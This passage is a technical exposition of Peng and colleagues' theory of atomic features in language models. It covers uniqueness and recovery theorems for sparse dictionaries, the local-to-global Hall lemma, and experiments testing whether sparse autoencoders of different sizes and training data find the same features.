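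But the theorem's guarantee still requires more than (k − 1)N vectors for each of these combinations, which is an impossible amount of data for a million features. This number is sufficient but may be far more than necessary. In small simulations by Garfinkle and Hillar, recovery quickly became almost certain once the data exceeded a small fraction of it. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) proves that on the order of n log n random samples are enough for data with n dimensions. But that result requires a dictionary with no more directions than dimensions, so it doesn't apply when there is superposition.

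### The theorem for language models

None of these results compares dictionaries of different sizes and sparsities. That comparison matters for language models because an interpretability researcher doesn't know M or K, and might prefer a dictionary with fewer directions even if a few more are active on each text. Peng and colleagues make this comparison. They define an (m, k)-dictionary as m directions of length 1 and a rule that gives every input m non-negative strengths, at most k of them non-zero. The directions must satisfy the lower restricted isometry property for combinations of up to 2k directions, with the same γ for all dictionaries.

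In Postulate 1, they assume that there is an (M, K)-dictionary A, z, which they call the atomic dictionary, such that f(x) = Az(x) for every input x. This is an exact form of the linear representation hypothesis.

The theorem also requires the inputs to be varied enough. For any K atoms, each input on which no other atom is active gives a point in K-dimensional space, whose coordinates are the strengths of the K atoms. The rule z is K-rich if, for every choice of K atoms, no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces covers all these points. For two atoms, this means the ratio of their strengths takes infinitely many values.

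A rival (m, k)-dictionary is efficient if it meets any one of three conditions:

- (a) It has the same size and sparsity as the atomic dictionary (m = M and k = K).
- (b) It needs fewer active features (k < K), whatever its size.
- (c) It has fewer directions and needs less than twice as many active features (m < M and k < 2K).

By Theorem 1, if z is K-rich, and an efficient dictionary B, u satisfies f(x) = Bu(x) for every input x, then B, u is the atomic dictionary, up to the order of the features.

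Since the atomic dictionary doesn't meet condition (b) or (c), no exact dictionary can meet either. So no dictionary of any size can describe all the inputs with fewer than K active features each, and a dictionary with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K features on some input. If M is a million and K is 20, having one direction fewer raises the maximum number of active features from 20 to at least 40.

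The theorem allows other dictionaries that describe every vector exactly but less sparsely. For instance, replacing a_1 with the direction of a_1 − a_2 gives a dictionary of the same size. A text that used a_1 then needs both the new direction and a_2, so some texts have K + 1 active features.

It also follows that a model can have at most one rich dictionary. If it had two, they would have the same K by condition (b), and would then be identical by conditions (a) and (c).

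### How the proof works

The first step uses richness to show that a single set of rival directions can describe every combination of a given set of atoms. Let S be any set of K atoms. The rival dictionary describes each input that uses only these atoms with some set T of k directions, which may differ between inputs. For each T, the strengths of the atoms in S that T can describe form a subspace of the K-dimensional space of strengths. There are finitely many sets T, and together their subspaces contain the strengths for all these inputs, so by richness at least one subspace must be the whole space. The corresponding T can describe every combination of the atoms in S, so the subspace that S spans lies inside the subspace that T spans.

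A K-dimensional subspace can't fit inside one with fewer dimensions, so k must be at least K. This rules out condition (b).

Under condition (a), the subspaces of S and T have the same dimension, so they are equal. Each set of K atoms therefore corresponds to its own set of K rival directions. If two sets of atoms have only one atom in common, their subspaces meet only along that atom's direction. The corresponding rival subspaces meet along the same line, which contains a rival direction. Because the atom and this rival direction both have length 1 and strengths can't be negative, the two directions are equal. Repeating this for every atom shows that the dictionaries have the same directions, and the codes must then agree too.

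Condition (c) needs a different argument, because the subspace of S may now be only a small part of the subspace of T. Peng and colleagues draw a link from each atom to every rival direction needed to rebuild it. They then use two facts about groups of atoms:

- A group of up to 2K atoms has links to at least as many rival directions as it has atoms. The atoms are linearly independent, and n independent vectors can't all be combinations of fewer than n directions.
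- A group of up to K atoms has links to at most k rival directions, because a single set T describes all of them. Since k is less than 2K, that is at most 2K − 1 directions.

Hall's theorem, a classical result about matching, implies that each atom can be paired with its own linked rival direction exactly when every group of atoms has links to at least as many directions as it has atoms. The first fact guarantees this only for groups of up to 2K atoms. Peng and colleagues prove a new lemma, the local-to-global Hall lemma, that extends it to groups of every size. The rival must then have at least M directions, which contradicts condition (c).

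The lemma has a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose some group has too few linked directions, and let C be a smallest such group. By the first fact, C has more than 2K atoms. It has links to exactly one direction fewer than it has atoms.
2. Set aside one atom r. Every smaller group satisfies Hall's condition, so each of the other atoms in C can have its own direction, and together they use all the directions linked to C.
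3. Build a tree starting from r. Attach an atom j to an atom i already in the tree if i also has a link to j's own direction. The tree can always grow until it contains all of C, because otherwise the atoms in it would be a smaller group with too few directions.
4. Take a connected part of the tree with 2K + 1 atoms. It has 2K branches, and each branch stands for a different direction linked to the atoms at both of its ends.
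5. Colour the atoms black and white so that neighbours have different colours. One of the colours has at most K atoms, and every branch has an end of that colour. These atoms therefore have links to at least 2K directions, which contradicts the second fact.

Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions of their theorems themselves and used AI to prove the final statements. They verified their theoretical results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. This confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it remains open whether language models satisfy those assumptions.

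### Five directions in four dimensions

The earlier example of five directions in four dimensions is small enough that we can follow the whole argument. Let the directions be the four axes, e_1 to e_4, and s = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2. There are M = 5 features, and at most K = 2 are active at once. Suppose every pair of features occurs with infinitely many ratios of strengths.

We can identify even s from the flat sheets described earlier, although it is half the sum of the others. Combinations of e_1 and s have the form (p, q, q, q) and combinations of e_2 and s have the form (q, p, q, q), so only vectors along s have both forms.

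Without s, the four axes can still produce every vector, but e_1 + s equals (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and needs all four of them. Removing one direction has doubled the largest number of active features from two to four. By Theorem 1, no other choice of four directions could reduce that number to three.

If the rival directions are the four axes, each of the atoms e_1 to e_4 links only to itself, while s links to all four. The lemma's tree then has s in the middle and a branch to each of the other atoms. The smaller colour contains only s, which links to four directions. With k = 3, even a pair of atoms could link to at most three.

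### The cost of a much smaller dictionary

Theorem 1 gives the same minimum of 2K whether the rival saves one direction or half of them. Theorem 4 of Peng and colleagues gives a minimum that grows with the saving. It holds for almost every choice of M unit directions in d dimensions, with M greater than d. If the atomic dictionary is K-rich, then any other exact dictionary with M′ directions, where M′ also exceeds d, needs a sparsity K′ of at least

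1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M

The proof counts degrees of freedom. Specifying a direction in d dimensions takes d − 1 numbers, so specifying all M atoms takes M(d − 1). The rival's M′ directions take M′(d − 1) numbers. Each atom must also be a combination of at most K′ of those directions, and specifying the proportions takes up to K′ − 1 numbers per atom. If the rival's total, M′(d − 1) + M(K′ − 1), is smaller than M(d − 1), such rivals can account for only a negligible share of the possible sets of atoms. Sard's theorem, a result about smooth maps between spaces of different dimensions, makes this step precise.

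For a million atoms in 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary 1% smaller than the atomic one needs at least 32 active features on some input, and one 10% smaller needs at least 309. If K is 20, Theorem 1 already gives a minimum of 40, so Theorem 4 gives a stronger bound only for dictionaries more than about 1.3% smaller. Theorem 4 also rules out any dictionary half the size of the atomic one or smaller, because the lower restricted isometry property limits K′ to half the number of dimensions.

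*An Incidence Geometry approach to Dictionary Learning* (Sitharam, Tarifi and Wang, 2014) proved that, for random data points and a fixed sparsity, the dictionary has to grow in proportion to the number of points. Theorem 4 is similar, but the atoms take the place of the data points because the rival has to rebuild each atom.

"Almost every" is a significant restriction, because training doesn't choose directions at random. In the toy networks of Prieto and colleagues, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle. If twelve directions lay exactly in one plane, three well-chosen directions could replace them all. Such a set of atoms could be an exception to Theorem 4. It would also violate Postulate 1 for any K above 1, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

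### Do language models meet the assumptions?

The postulate requires f(x) to equal Az(x) exactly. Real models round their numbers, and their vectors may contain information that has no sparse description. Garfinkle and Hillar's result suggests that a small remainder would change the recovered features only slightly, provided it is below a certain threshold. They give an example with two perpendicular features that each occur alone at strength 1. A different dictionary can replace both features with one direction halfway between them and still come within about 0.71 of each vector. If an error that large is allowed, one direction is enough to fit the data. The threshold for a given dictionary depends on constants that are generally intractable to compute, so it is hard to say how large the remainder in a language model could be before the result no longer applies.

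K must be large enough for the input with the most active features. A long article that touches on dozens of subjects, for example, presumably activates more features than a headline. A larger K makes the other conditions harder to meet, because more directions have to be independent and larger combinations of features have to occur.

Measuring economy by the largest number of features active in any text is also a choice, and using the average would sometimes select a different dictionary. Suppose every text has two active features and half of all texts have the same pair. Giving that pair its own direction adds one direction and reduces the average number of active features from 2 to 1.5. The maximum stays at 2, so the extra direction brings no benefit by the standard of Theorem 1.

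Richness is harder to accept, because it requires every combination of K atoms to occur with no other atom active. The inputs can be any texts, including ones that nobody would write. Strictly, richness also requires infinitely many inputs, and a model with a limited input length can receive only finitely many. But Hillar and Sommer's counting argument works with a finite number of inputs, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens.

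The more serious problem is that some features imply others. A text about tennis is also about sport, so no text can have the tennis feature without the sport feature. Peng and colleagues show what happens in such a case. Let z_s and a_s be the strength and direction of sport, and z_t and a_t those of tennis. Then for any λ of zero or more,

z_s a_s + z_t a_t = (z_s + λz_t)a_s + z_t(a_t − λa_s)

The right-hand side subtracts some of the sport direction from the tennis direction and compensates by increasing the strength of sport. It has the same number of active features as the left-hand side, and none of the strengths is negative. We can't determine from the vectors which version is correct.

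Garfinkle and Hillar's weaker condition on combinations also fails here, because every combination that contains tennis also contains sport. Intersecting the subspaces of those combinations gives the plane spanned by the tennis and sport directions, instead of a line along the tennis direction. The sport direction doesn't have this problem, because other texts combine sport with football or swimming.

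Peng and colleagues point out that both versions of the tennis feature are active on the same texts. So for features that imply others, a defender of the atomic hypothesis can claim at most that the set of texts on which each is active is unique. The directions of these features are partly a matter of convention. Hierarchies are so common in language that this probably affects a large share of features.

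The lower restricted isometry property excludes any dictionary that contains a composite and its parts if the composite's direction is the sum of theirs. Suppose a model had directions for "tennis" and "final", and its direction for "tennis final" was exactly their sum, scaled to length 1. These three directions are linearly dependent, but even at K = 2 the property requires any four directions to be linearly independent.

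The condition rightly excludes exact sums, which make the strengths unrecoverable, as in the earlier example of three directions in a plane. But it also excludes composites that are nearly sums. If the parts are perpendicular and the composite has an extra component one fifth as long as either part, the dictionary meets the condition only if γ is at most about 0.1, and the theory does not specify γ.

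The property can also be stricter than necessary. It excludes the earlier colour example, even though every vector there has exactly one code when at most two colours are active. For K of 2 or more, the definition of a dictionary therefore already requires that no feature is a mixture of one or two others. This is part of what makes the features "atomic", and Theorem 1 does not derive it from the vectors.

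Even if all these conditions are reasonable, Theorem 1 shows only that a rich sparse description would be unique if one existed. It gives no evidence that a language model has one. Peng and colleagues remark that some readers might take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. If it seems implausible that a trained network contains a single correct list of concepts, one of the assumptions behind this conclusion may be false.

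Even a useless dictionary that gives each text its own direction, with K = 1, satisfies the postulate for a finite collection of texts, as long as no two of the vectors are too close to parallel. This dictionary is also 1-rich, so Theorem 1 implies that any smaller dictionary must use at least two features on some text. The atomic hypothesis is interesting only if M is far smaller than the number of possible texts while K stays small, and whether this holds for a language model is an empirical question.

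Theorem 1 can't be tested directly because it concerns dictionaries that reproduce every vector exactly. A real SAE makes errors and may have far fewer units than there are atoms, so a test requires predicting what such an undersized dictionary would learn.

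## What an SAE smaller than the set of atoms should find

Nobody knows how many atoms a language model has, if any, and the capacity results of Garg and colleagues allow for an enormous number. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) assumes that SAEs for language models always have fewer units than the model has features. The training texts are also incomplete, and some atoms may hardly ever occur in them.

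Peng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE dictionary with fewer directions than there are atoms still contains close copies of the most common atoms. They call this the recovery principle. When those conditions hold, an SAE with 4,096 directions for a million atoms should closely match some individual atoms, rather than use every direction for a group of a couple of hundred related ones.

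### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues illustrate this with someone who looks out of the window every day, usually sees a tree beside a sidewalk, and has to describe the view with a very small vocabulary. The word "sidewalktree" would save space. But describing a tree without a sidewalk would then take a second word, "nosidewalk", giving "nosidewalk sidewalktree". This vocabulary has as many words as one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and its descriptions are longer.

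The same trade-off appears in reconstruction error. Suppose "tree" and "sidewalk" have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 whenever they occur. They occur together on 80% of days, and each occurs alone on 10%. The best one-direction dictionary uses the mixture halfway between them, which has an average squared error of 0.1, compared with 0.9 for the "tree" direction. A two-direction dictionary with "tree" and "sidewalk" has no error. One with the mixture and "tree" has an error of 0.05, because strengths can't be negative and so a sidewalk on its own can't be reconstructed exactly.

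Theorem 2 concerns dictionaries with m directions and at most K active features, the same K as for the atoms. The directions must satisfy the lower restricted isometry property. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, averaged over a distribution of training texts. The learned dictionary's loss must be at most a fixed multiple, C₀, of the lowest loss possible for a dictionary of its size.

Because the match with an atom is only approximate, the theorem needs a standard for it, a number η below 1. There are two kinds of recovery:

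- **Direction recovery** means that some learned direction has a cosine similarity above η with the atom's direction.
- **Activation recovery** means that some learned feature, when its activation exceeds a threshold τ, detects the atom with an F1 score above η.

The F1 score combines misses and false alarms in one number. It is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses. If the tennis atom is active on 100 texts, and a learned feature exceeds its threshold on 90 of them and on 30 other texts, the F1 score is 180/220, or about 0.82.

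The training distribution also has to be regular, which means three things:

- Every text has exactly K active atoms, with strengths between 0 and 1.
- Whenever one atom is active, any other given atom is absent with a probability of at least ρ, a fixed positive number.
- For every set of K atoms that occurs, all combinations of strengths between 0 and 1 are possible, and their probability density stays between two positive constants, c₋ and c₊.

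The second condition rules out a world in which every tree stands beside a sidewalk and every sidewalk has a tree, because no amount of data could separate the two. Regularity is weaker in one way than the richness condition of Theorem 1, since it allows many combinations of atoms never to occur. But the assumption that the number of active atoms is fixed is plainly unrealistic, and Peng and colleagues describe it as a simplification.

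Let p_i be the prevalence of atom i, and let T(m) be the total prevalence of all atoms except the m most common ones. T(m) is also the average number of these rarer atoms that are active on a text. By Theorem 2, for every η there is a constant C such that the learned dictionary recovers both the direction and the activations of every atom with

p_i ≥ C · T(m)

For example, suppose a text has 20 active atoms and on average 19.9 of them are among the m most common. Then T(m) is 0.1, and if C were 1, the theorem would guarantee that the SAE finds every atom that is active on at least 10% of texts. A larger dictionary has a smaller T(m), so the guarantee extends to rarer atoms. The theorem doesn't cover the other learned directions, which may be mixtures.

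### How the proof works

The proof compares the learned dictionary with one that simply contains the m most common atoms.

1. **Bound the loss.** The comparison dictionary leaves out T(m) active atoms per text on average, and its loss is at most K · T(m). The loss E of the learned dictionary is therefore at most C₀K · T(m).
2. **Set aside the badly reconstructed texts.** Group the texts by which K atoms are active. Call a set of atoms good if the average squared error on its texts is at most a small number δ. The bad sets can then account for at most a share E/δ of all texts.
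3. **Match each good set of atoms with one set of learned directions.** The vectors built from the same K atoms might use different learned directions in different places, and the number of possible sets grows with m. But the lower restricted isometry property means that nearby vectors have similar codes, so a learned direction with a large strength at one vector stays active in a small ball around it. Start with a ball of vectors built from the K atoms and find one such direction. Then move to a smaller ball inside the first, in which that direction stays active, and find a second one. After K steps, the same K learned directions are active throughout the last ball, and there is no room for others. These directions must span nearly the same subspace as the atoms.
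4. **Isolate a single atom.** Atom i occurs without any given other atom on at least a share ρp_i of texts. If this is more than the share of texts in bad sets, some good set contains i but not the other atom. The good sets that contain i therefore have only i in common. The corresponding learned sets also have exactly one direction in common, and it is close to a_i.
5. **Compare the activations.** That learned direction belongs to a good set's learned partner exactly when atom i belongs to the good set. So the learned feature and the atom are active on almost the same texts. The exceptions are texts in bad sets, texts with an unusually large error, and texts on which the atom is too weak for the learned feature to reach the threshold τ. The upper limit on the density keeps this last group small.

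The argument works whenever E is at most cp_i, for a sufficiently small constant c. By step 1, this holds if p_i is at least (C₀K/c) · T(m), so we can take C = C₀K/c. C depends on η, K, γ, C₀ and the regularity constants, but not on m or M. Without the shrinking balls in step 3, C would increase with the size of the dictionary.

### How many atoms the theorem guarantees

If prevalence follows a power law, p_i is proportional to i^(−α), where i is now the atom's rank. For α above 1 and many atoms, the sum of all the terms beyond the m-th is roughly m^(1−α)/(α − 1). The condition p_i ≥ C · T(m) then holds for ranks up to about

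m^(1−1/α)

times a constant. If α is 1.6, the exponent is 0.375, which gives about 23 atoms for an SAE with 4,096 units and about 83 for one with 131,072. Making the SAE 32 times as large less than quadruples the guaranteed number, so the guaranteed share of the SAE's features falls from about 0.6% to 0.06%. If α is 1 or less, the total prevalence of the rare atoms grows without limit as M increases, and the calculation gives no useful guarantee.

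Even 23 is far too optimistic, because it leaves out the constant C. In the proof, the first ball in step 3 has radius γ/4, and each later radius is γ/(16K) times the previous one. With K = 8 and γ = 1, the most favourable value of γ, the radius starts at 1/4 and shrinks by a factor of 128 eight times, ending at 2⁻⁵⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The error threshold δ involves the tenth power of an even smaller number, so it is at most about 10⁻¹⁹⁰. Since C is larger than 1/δ, it is above 10¹⁹⁰.

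With α = 1.6 and an unlimited supply of atoms, a dictionary would need more than 10³⁰⁰ directions before this proof guaranteed that it contained even the most common atom. So although Theorem 2 shows that low loss eventually forces a dictionary to contain the common atoms, we can't use it to predict how many an SAE of any practical size will find.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak even in its power-law form and hope for stronger versions. They suggest it is weak partly because the theorem covers every dictionary with a low enough loss and doesn't use the particular structure of the best ones.

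### When one feature implies another

Theorem 2 doesn't cover sport and tennis, because tennis never occurs without sport. Theorem 3 extends the principle to simple hierarchies. The atoms form N families, each with one parent and two children, so M is 3N. Each text activates K/2 families, and each active family contributes its parent and exactly one child. Each child must have a reasonable chance of being the active one, whichever families are active. Peng and colleagues say the result can be generalised to families with more than two children.

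In this theorem, p_i is the prevalence of a whole family, and T is the total over the families outside the m/3 most common (rounded down), because keeping a family takes three directions. If p_i is at least a constant times T, the learned dictionary has a separate feature for the parent and for each of the two children, and each feature is active on nearly the same texts as the parent or child it matches.

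Theorem 3 guarantees only activation recovery because the direction of a child feature is not unique, as the earlier rewriting of sport and tennis showed. If sport has strength 0.5 and tennis 0.4, subtracting half the sport direction from the tennis direction and raising the strength of sport to 0.7 leaves the vector unchanged.

The opposite change, adding the whole sport direction to the tennis direction, can also affect the activations. To keep the description exact, the strength of tennis must be subtracted from that of sport. If the two strengths are always equal on tennis texts, the sport feature drops to zero on all of them, and a single composite direction replaces the two. This is called feature absorption, and it leaves an exact description of those texts that uses one feature fewer.

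Theorem 3 excludes this case by assuming that the strengths of parent and child fill the whole range between 0 and 1. Tennis is then sometimes stronger than sport, which would make the new strength of sport negative. The guarantee that the SAE keeps parents therefore depends on how freely the two strengths vary. If a real model represents sport and tennis in a nearly constant proportion, the theorem does little to rule out absorption.

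### Simulations with known atoms

Because the constants in the proof are so extreme, Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data. Each 512-dimensional vector was a sum of exactly K = 8 atoms, with random directions and with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One version had 4,096 unrelated atoms and the other had 1,024 families of three. The sampling weight of each atom or family fell with its rank as a power law, with exponents from 0.8 to 2.4.

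The SAEs had between 128 units and as many units as there were atoms. One set of runs varied the exponent with k fixed at 8, and another varied k from 1 to 32 with the exponent fixed at 1.6. With three random seeds for each setting, there were 468 training runs of about a billion examples each. Peng and colleagues measured recovery as the largest n for which the SAE had found at least 90% of the n most common atoms. They required a cosine of 0.9 for directions and an F1 score of 0.8 for activations. The SAEs recovered a much larger fraction of the atoms than the theorem guarantees.

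They also checked whether the features of each SAE had matches in every larger one, with a similarity of at least 0.8. At an exponent of 1.6 and with k = 8, the results were:

| Data | Similarity measure | Features with a match in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated atoms | Activations | 93.6–96.1%, depending on SAE size |
| Families | Activations | 91.9–99.1%, depending on SAE size |
| Families | Directions | 61.5% at 128 units, rising to 91.8% at 2,048 |

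The lower figure for directions in small SAEs is consistent with child directions being ambiguous, since a feature can be active on the same inputs in two SAEs but have a different direction in each.

The value of k mattered, although it didn't have to be exactly 8. When k was far too small, the activations in particular matched less well, even where the directions still matched. An SAE with k = 4 has to describe eight atoms with four directions, so a feature may not be among the top four on texts that contain its atom. Such an SAE also has more to gain from directions that combine several atoms.

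The choice of k may also matter because it affects how often units are active. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen et al., 2026) found in controlled experiments that an SAE unit reliably learns a single feature when the unit is active about as often as the feature occurs. The average unit of a top-k SAE is active on k/m of inputs, so a poor choice of k could make many units active too often or too rarely. Nobody knows K for a real model, so it is hard to tell a badly chosen k from a failure of the hypothesis.

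### Where small SAEs fall short

Other simulations also support the idea that SAEs favour common features, but suggest that SAEs recover them less cleanly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs with one unit per feature on 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When the features differed in frequency, every type of SAE captured only the most frequent ones. When all features were equally frequent, three of the four types explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The fourth type, top-k SAEs, recovered nearly all of them.

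Those three failures are consistent with Theorem 2. A dictionary of the true features would have had zero error, so the loss of these SAEs was not within any constant factor of the best possible. The failures show that a reconstruction can look fairly good and still be very far from meeting the theorem's condition.

The artificial data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are closer to language, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, correlations and hierarchies among the features, and an average of 34 active at once. SAEs with 4,096 units reached an average F1 score of about 0.88 at best. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the SAEs did not extract all the available information. Feature prevalence in these data falls with an exponent of only 0.5, so rare features carry far more weight than in the power-law calculation. *Are Sparse Autoencoder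 Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data, with the working assumption that 4,096-unit SAEs learn roughly the first 4,096 features.

One cause of the shortfall may be hedging, a term introduced in *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025). An SAE with room for only one of two correlated features can often lower its loss by mixing a little of the other into the same direction. In one of the paper's examples, the SAE has a single unit, and a parent feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with its child on 10%. The two features have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1. Using the parent's exact direction gives a loss of 0.1. Tilting it about 17 degrees towards the child gives the lowest loss, about 0.07.

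Hedging is partly compatible with the recovery principle. The tilted direction has a cosine of about 0.96 with the parent's, and the learned feature is active exactly when the parent is, so it would count as recovered under Theorem 2's definitions with η = 0.9. But a feature only slightly more common than the ones left out can be badly mixed with them. The learned direction was not mixed this way when the two features were independent.

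Chanin and colleagues also looked for hedging in SAEs trained on two small language models. They added 64 units to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how much further the old directions moved along the new ones than expected by chance. This movement was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 units or fewer than in larger ones, but some remained even at 65,536 units. The decline with size is consistent with larger SAEs recovering atoms more cleanly, but the remaining movement suggests that even the common features of a fairly large SAE are slightly impure.

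Theorem 2 also assumes that training finds a dictionary with a nearly optimal loss. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves, in a related setting, that the global optima recover the true features, but that training can also end at local optima that show feature absorption. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui et al. solve their own model exactly and conclude that SAEs generally fail to fully recover all the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

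The theorem compares an SAE's loss with that of dictionaries whose strengths can come from any rule, however complicated, and an SAE's simple encoder may not get close to that standard. Ordinary training also doesn't ensure that the learned directions satisfy the lower restricted isometry property.

### Three predictions

Nobody has a list of a language model's atoms to check an SAE against, so Peng and colleagues derive three predictions that researchers can test without such a list.

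**P1: Many features of a small SAE should have matches in every larger SAE trained on the same data.** T(m) shrinks as the dictionary grows, so a larger dictionary recovers every atom that the theorem guarantees for a smaller one. If two learned directions are both within 22.5 degrees of the same atom, they are within 45 degrees of each other, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. The features that persist should also tend to be more prevalent. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an earlier version of the theory, called this the stability principle.

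**P2: SAEs trained on different data should share many features.** The atoms belong to the model, and the data affect only how common each one is. An SAE trained on encyclopedia articles and another trained on recipes should both recover the atoms that are common in both collections. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. These directions depend on which features tend to occur together, so they should change more from one collection to another than the SAE features do.

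**P3: Sufficiently large SAEs should recover both broad features and the narrower ones that imply them.** This follows from Theorem 3. Earlier studies found that a broad feature in a small SAE can split into several narrow ones in a larger SAE, with no feature left for the whole category. If the theory is right, the broad feature should return in an even larger SAE, provided k is large enough for the broad and narrow features to be active together. Peng and colleagues call this temporary loss mesoscale feature splitting.

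None of the predictions is quantitative. If only 5% of features persisted, a defender could point to the huge constant in Theorem 2, and the roughly 70% that Peng and colleagues found for SAEs with 4,096 units is far more than the theorem guarantees. A high figure for P1 could also have other causes, since two SAEs trained by the same method on the same texts might agree even without atoms. Confirmation of P2 would be harder to explain this way, especially if PCA directions do not match across the same collections.

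P3 is the riskiest of the three predictions, because it requires the reversal of a trend researchers had already seen. But if broad features never returned, the atomic hypothesis could still be true. The SAEs might be too small, k might be too low, or the strengths of parent and child might vary too little for Theorem 3 to apply.

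## Do SAEs of different sizes and training data find the same features?

Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on embeddings of questions, answers and passages from 13 datasets, the largest of which is multilingual. They embedded questions and answers separately, which produced 89.8 million vectors for gemini-embedding-2 (Gemini) and 89.2 million for llama-embed-nemotron-8b (Nemotron). Nemotron's developers had fine-tuned it on the same 13 datasets. Most of the SAEs were trained on about two billion embeddings, counting repeats, so each vector appeared more than 20 times on average.

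### Matches across sizes

"The Atomic Representation Hypothesis for Language Models" tests P1 by looking for partners for each SAE's features in every larger SAE. A feature is persistent if it has a partner with a similarity of at least 0.7 in all of them. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the features were persistent for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. The table also gives the shares for a smaller and a larger SAE, and for versions of all three with k = 128.

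| Model | SAE size | Persistent directions, original k | Persistent directions, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Gemini | 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| Gemini | 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% |
| Nemotron | 512 | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| Nemotron | 4,096 | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| Nemotron | 32,768 | 38.9% | 41.5% |

The drop at 32,768 occurs even though the test is easier there, because features of that SAE need partners in only two larger SAEs, compared with five for the 4,096-feature SAE and eight for the smallest. But a large SAE contains many rare features, and the recovery principle guarantees recovery only of common ones. For Gemini, the number of persistent features still rises with size, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881. That is a 52-fold increase for an SAE 64 times as large, far more than Theorem 2 guarantees with the power law used earlier.

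The original SAEs had a larger k at larger sizes. To check whether the result depends on this, Peng and colleagues retrained only the smaller SAE in each comparison with k = 128. Persistence fell in five of the six cases, and fell most for Gemini. Some loss is unsurprising, because an SAE with 512 features and k = 128 uses a quarter of its features on every text, which is hardly sparse. The cleanest comparison is at 32,768, because the two larger SAEs already had k = 128. There, persistence is almost the same for the two models, at about 40%.

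When matched by activation, 59.7% of Gemini features and 66.4% of Nemotron features persist at 4,096. The search considered only the most promising candidates for each feature, so it may have missed some matches. Even so, the gap for Gemini suggests that some features keep roughly the same direction in larger SAEs but are active on different texts.

The test for persistence is also loose, because it matches the small SAE's features to those of each larger SAE separately and doesn't check whether a feature's partners resemble one another. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so a feature's partners in two larger SAEs could be perpendicular to each other. If the feature and its partners are all copies of one atom, the partners should also match each other. Counting how often they do would be a simple way to make the test stricter.

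When the 4,096-feature Gemini SAE was retrained from a different random seed, 72.7% of features were persistent, so the share doesn't depend on chance in a single training run.

### Common features persist more often

According to the recovery principle, the features that persist should be the common ones. Peng and colleagues measured a feature's prevalence as the share of texts on which its activation is above the median of all positive activations in its SAE. They calculated the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen persistent feature is more prevalent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one. An AUC of 0.5 would mean no relationship between prevalence and persistence.

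For the three SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 features, the AUC was between 0.80 and 0.82 for Gemini and between 0.82 and 0.92 for Nemotron. Excluding features with a prevalence of zero lowered it only slightly, so dead features don't explain the result. The relationship was weaker in the smallest SAEs, which is consistent with the theory because it guarantees fewer atoms for a small SAE.

The amount of data for each feature could also explain this relationship. A feature that belongs on one text in a million has only about 90 relevant texts in the whole corpus, so its learned direction depends heavily on those texts and on where training started. Common features have more data, and any method that learns from examples will usually estimate them more reliably. The theory's prediction of a link with prevalence could have turned out false, but a theory without atoms would make the same prediction.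 The link is also not always strong. In a comparison of SAEs with different seeds, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an AUC of only 0.610 for activation frequency alone, against 0.869 for a set of six statistics.

Peng and colleagues also compared the SAEs with k-means, a method that divides the texts into a chosen number of clusters. Increasing the number of clusters made all of them smaller, whereas larger SAEs had about as many broad features as smaller ones and added a long tail of narrow ones. The result for SAEs also held when their k was fixed at 128.

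Some of this contrast is built into the methods. K-means puts each text in exactly one cluster, so the average cluster must shrink from 0.2% of texts with 512 clusters to 0.0008% with 131,072. An SAE can use a broad and a narrow feature on the same text, so it can keep both, and the comparison shows that SAEs do. The comparison doesn't show how stable k-means clusters are, because Peng and colleagues compared only cluster sizes and did not check whether the same cluster centres reappear.

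### Matches across training data

For P2, they trained SAEs with 16,384 features and k = 64 on five mixtures of the datasets:

- the full corpus
- six datasets built from Wikipedia (42 million embeddings)
- six datasets not built from Wikipedia (20 million)
- two mixtures made by dividing the same 12 datasets at random (37 million and 25 million)

Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, depending on the pair of mixtures and the model. By activation, the range was 22% to 61%.

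The upper end of these ranges is hard to interpret because most pairs of mixtures share texts. The full corpus contains the other four mixtures, and only two of the ten pairs have no dataset in common. The Wikipedia mixture and the first random mixture share three datasets with about 31 million embeddings, which make up 74% of the Wikipedia mixture and 84% of the random one. But the lowest figure in the ranges is 26%, so even SAEs trained on separate datasets share at least a quarter of their directions.

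Two Gemini SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds match in 87% of their directions at 4,096 features, but in only 54.5% at 32,768. Some of the mismatch between SAEs trained on different data mixtures would therefore occur even if the data were identical.

The stricter, exclusive count, which includes only pairs without competitors, helps to rule out a trivial explanation for the matches. If all the learned directions had a large component in common, almost any two would be similar. Each feature would then have many possible partners, and the exclusive count would fall sharply. Across the training mixtures, it fell only slightly, to between 25% and 57%. Peng and colleagues applied the same check to the comparison of sizes.

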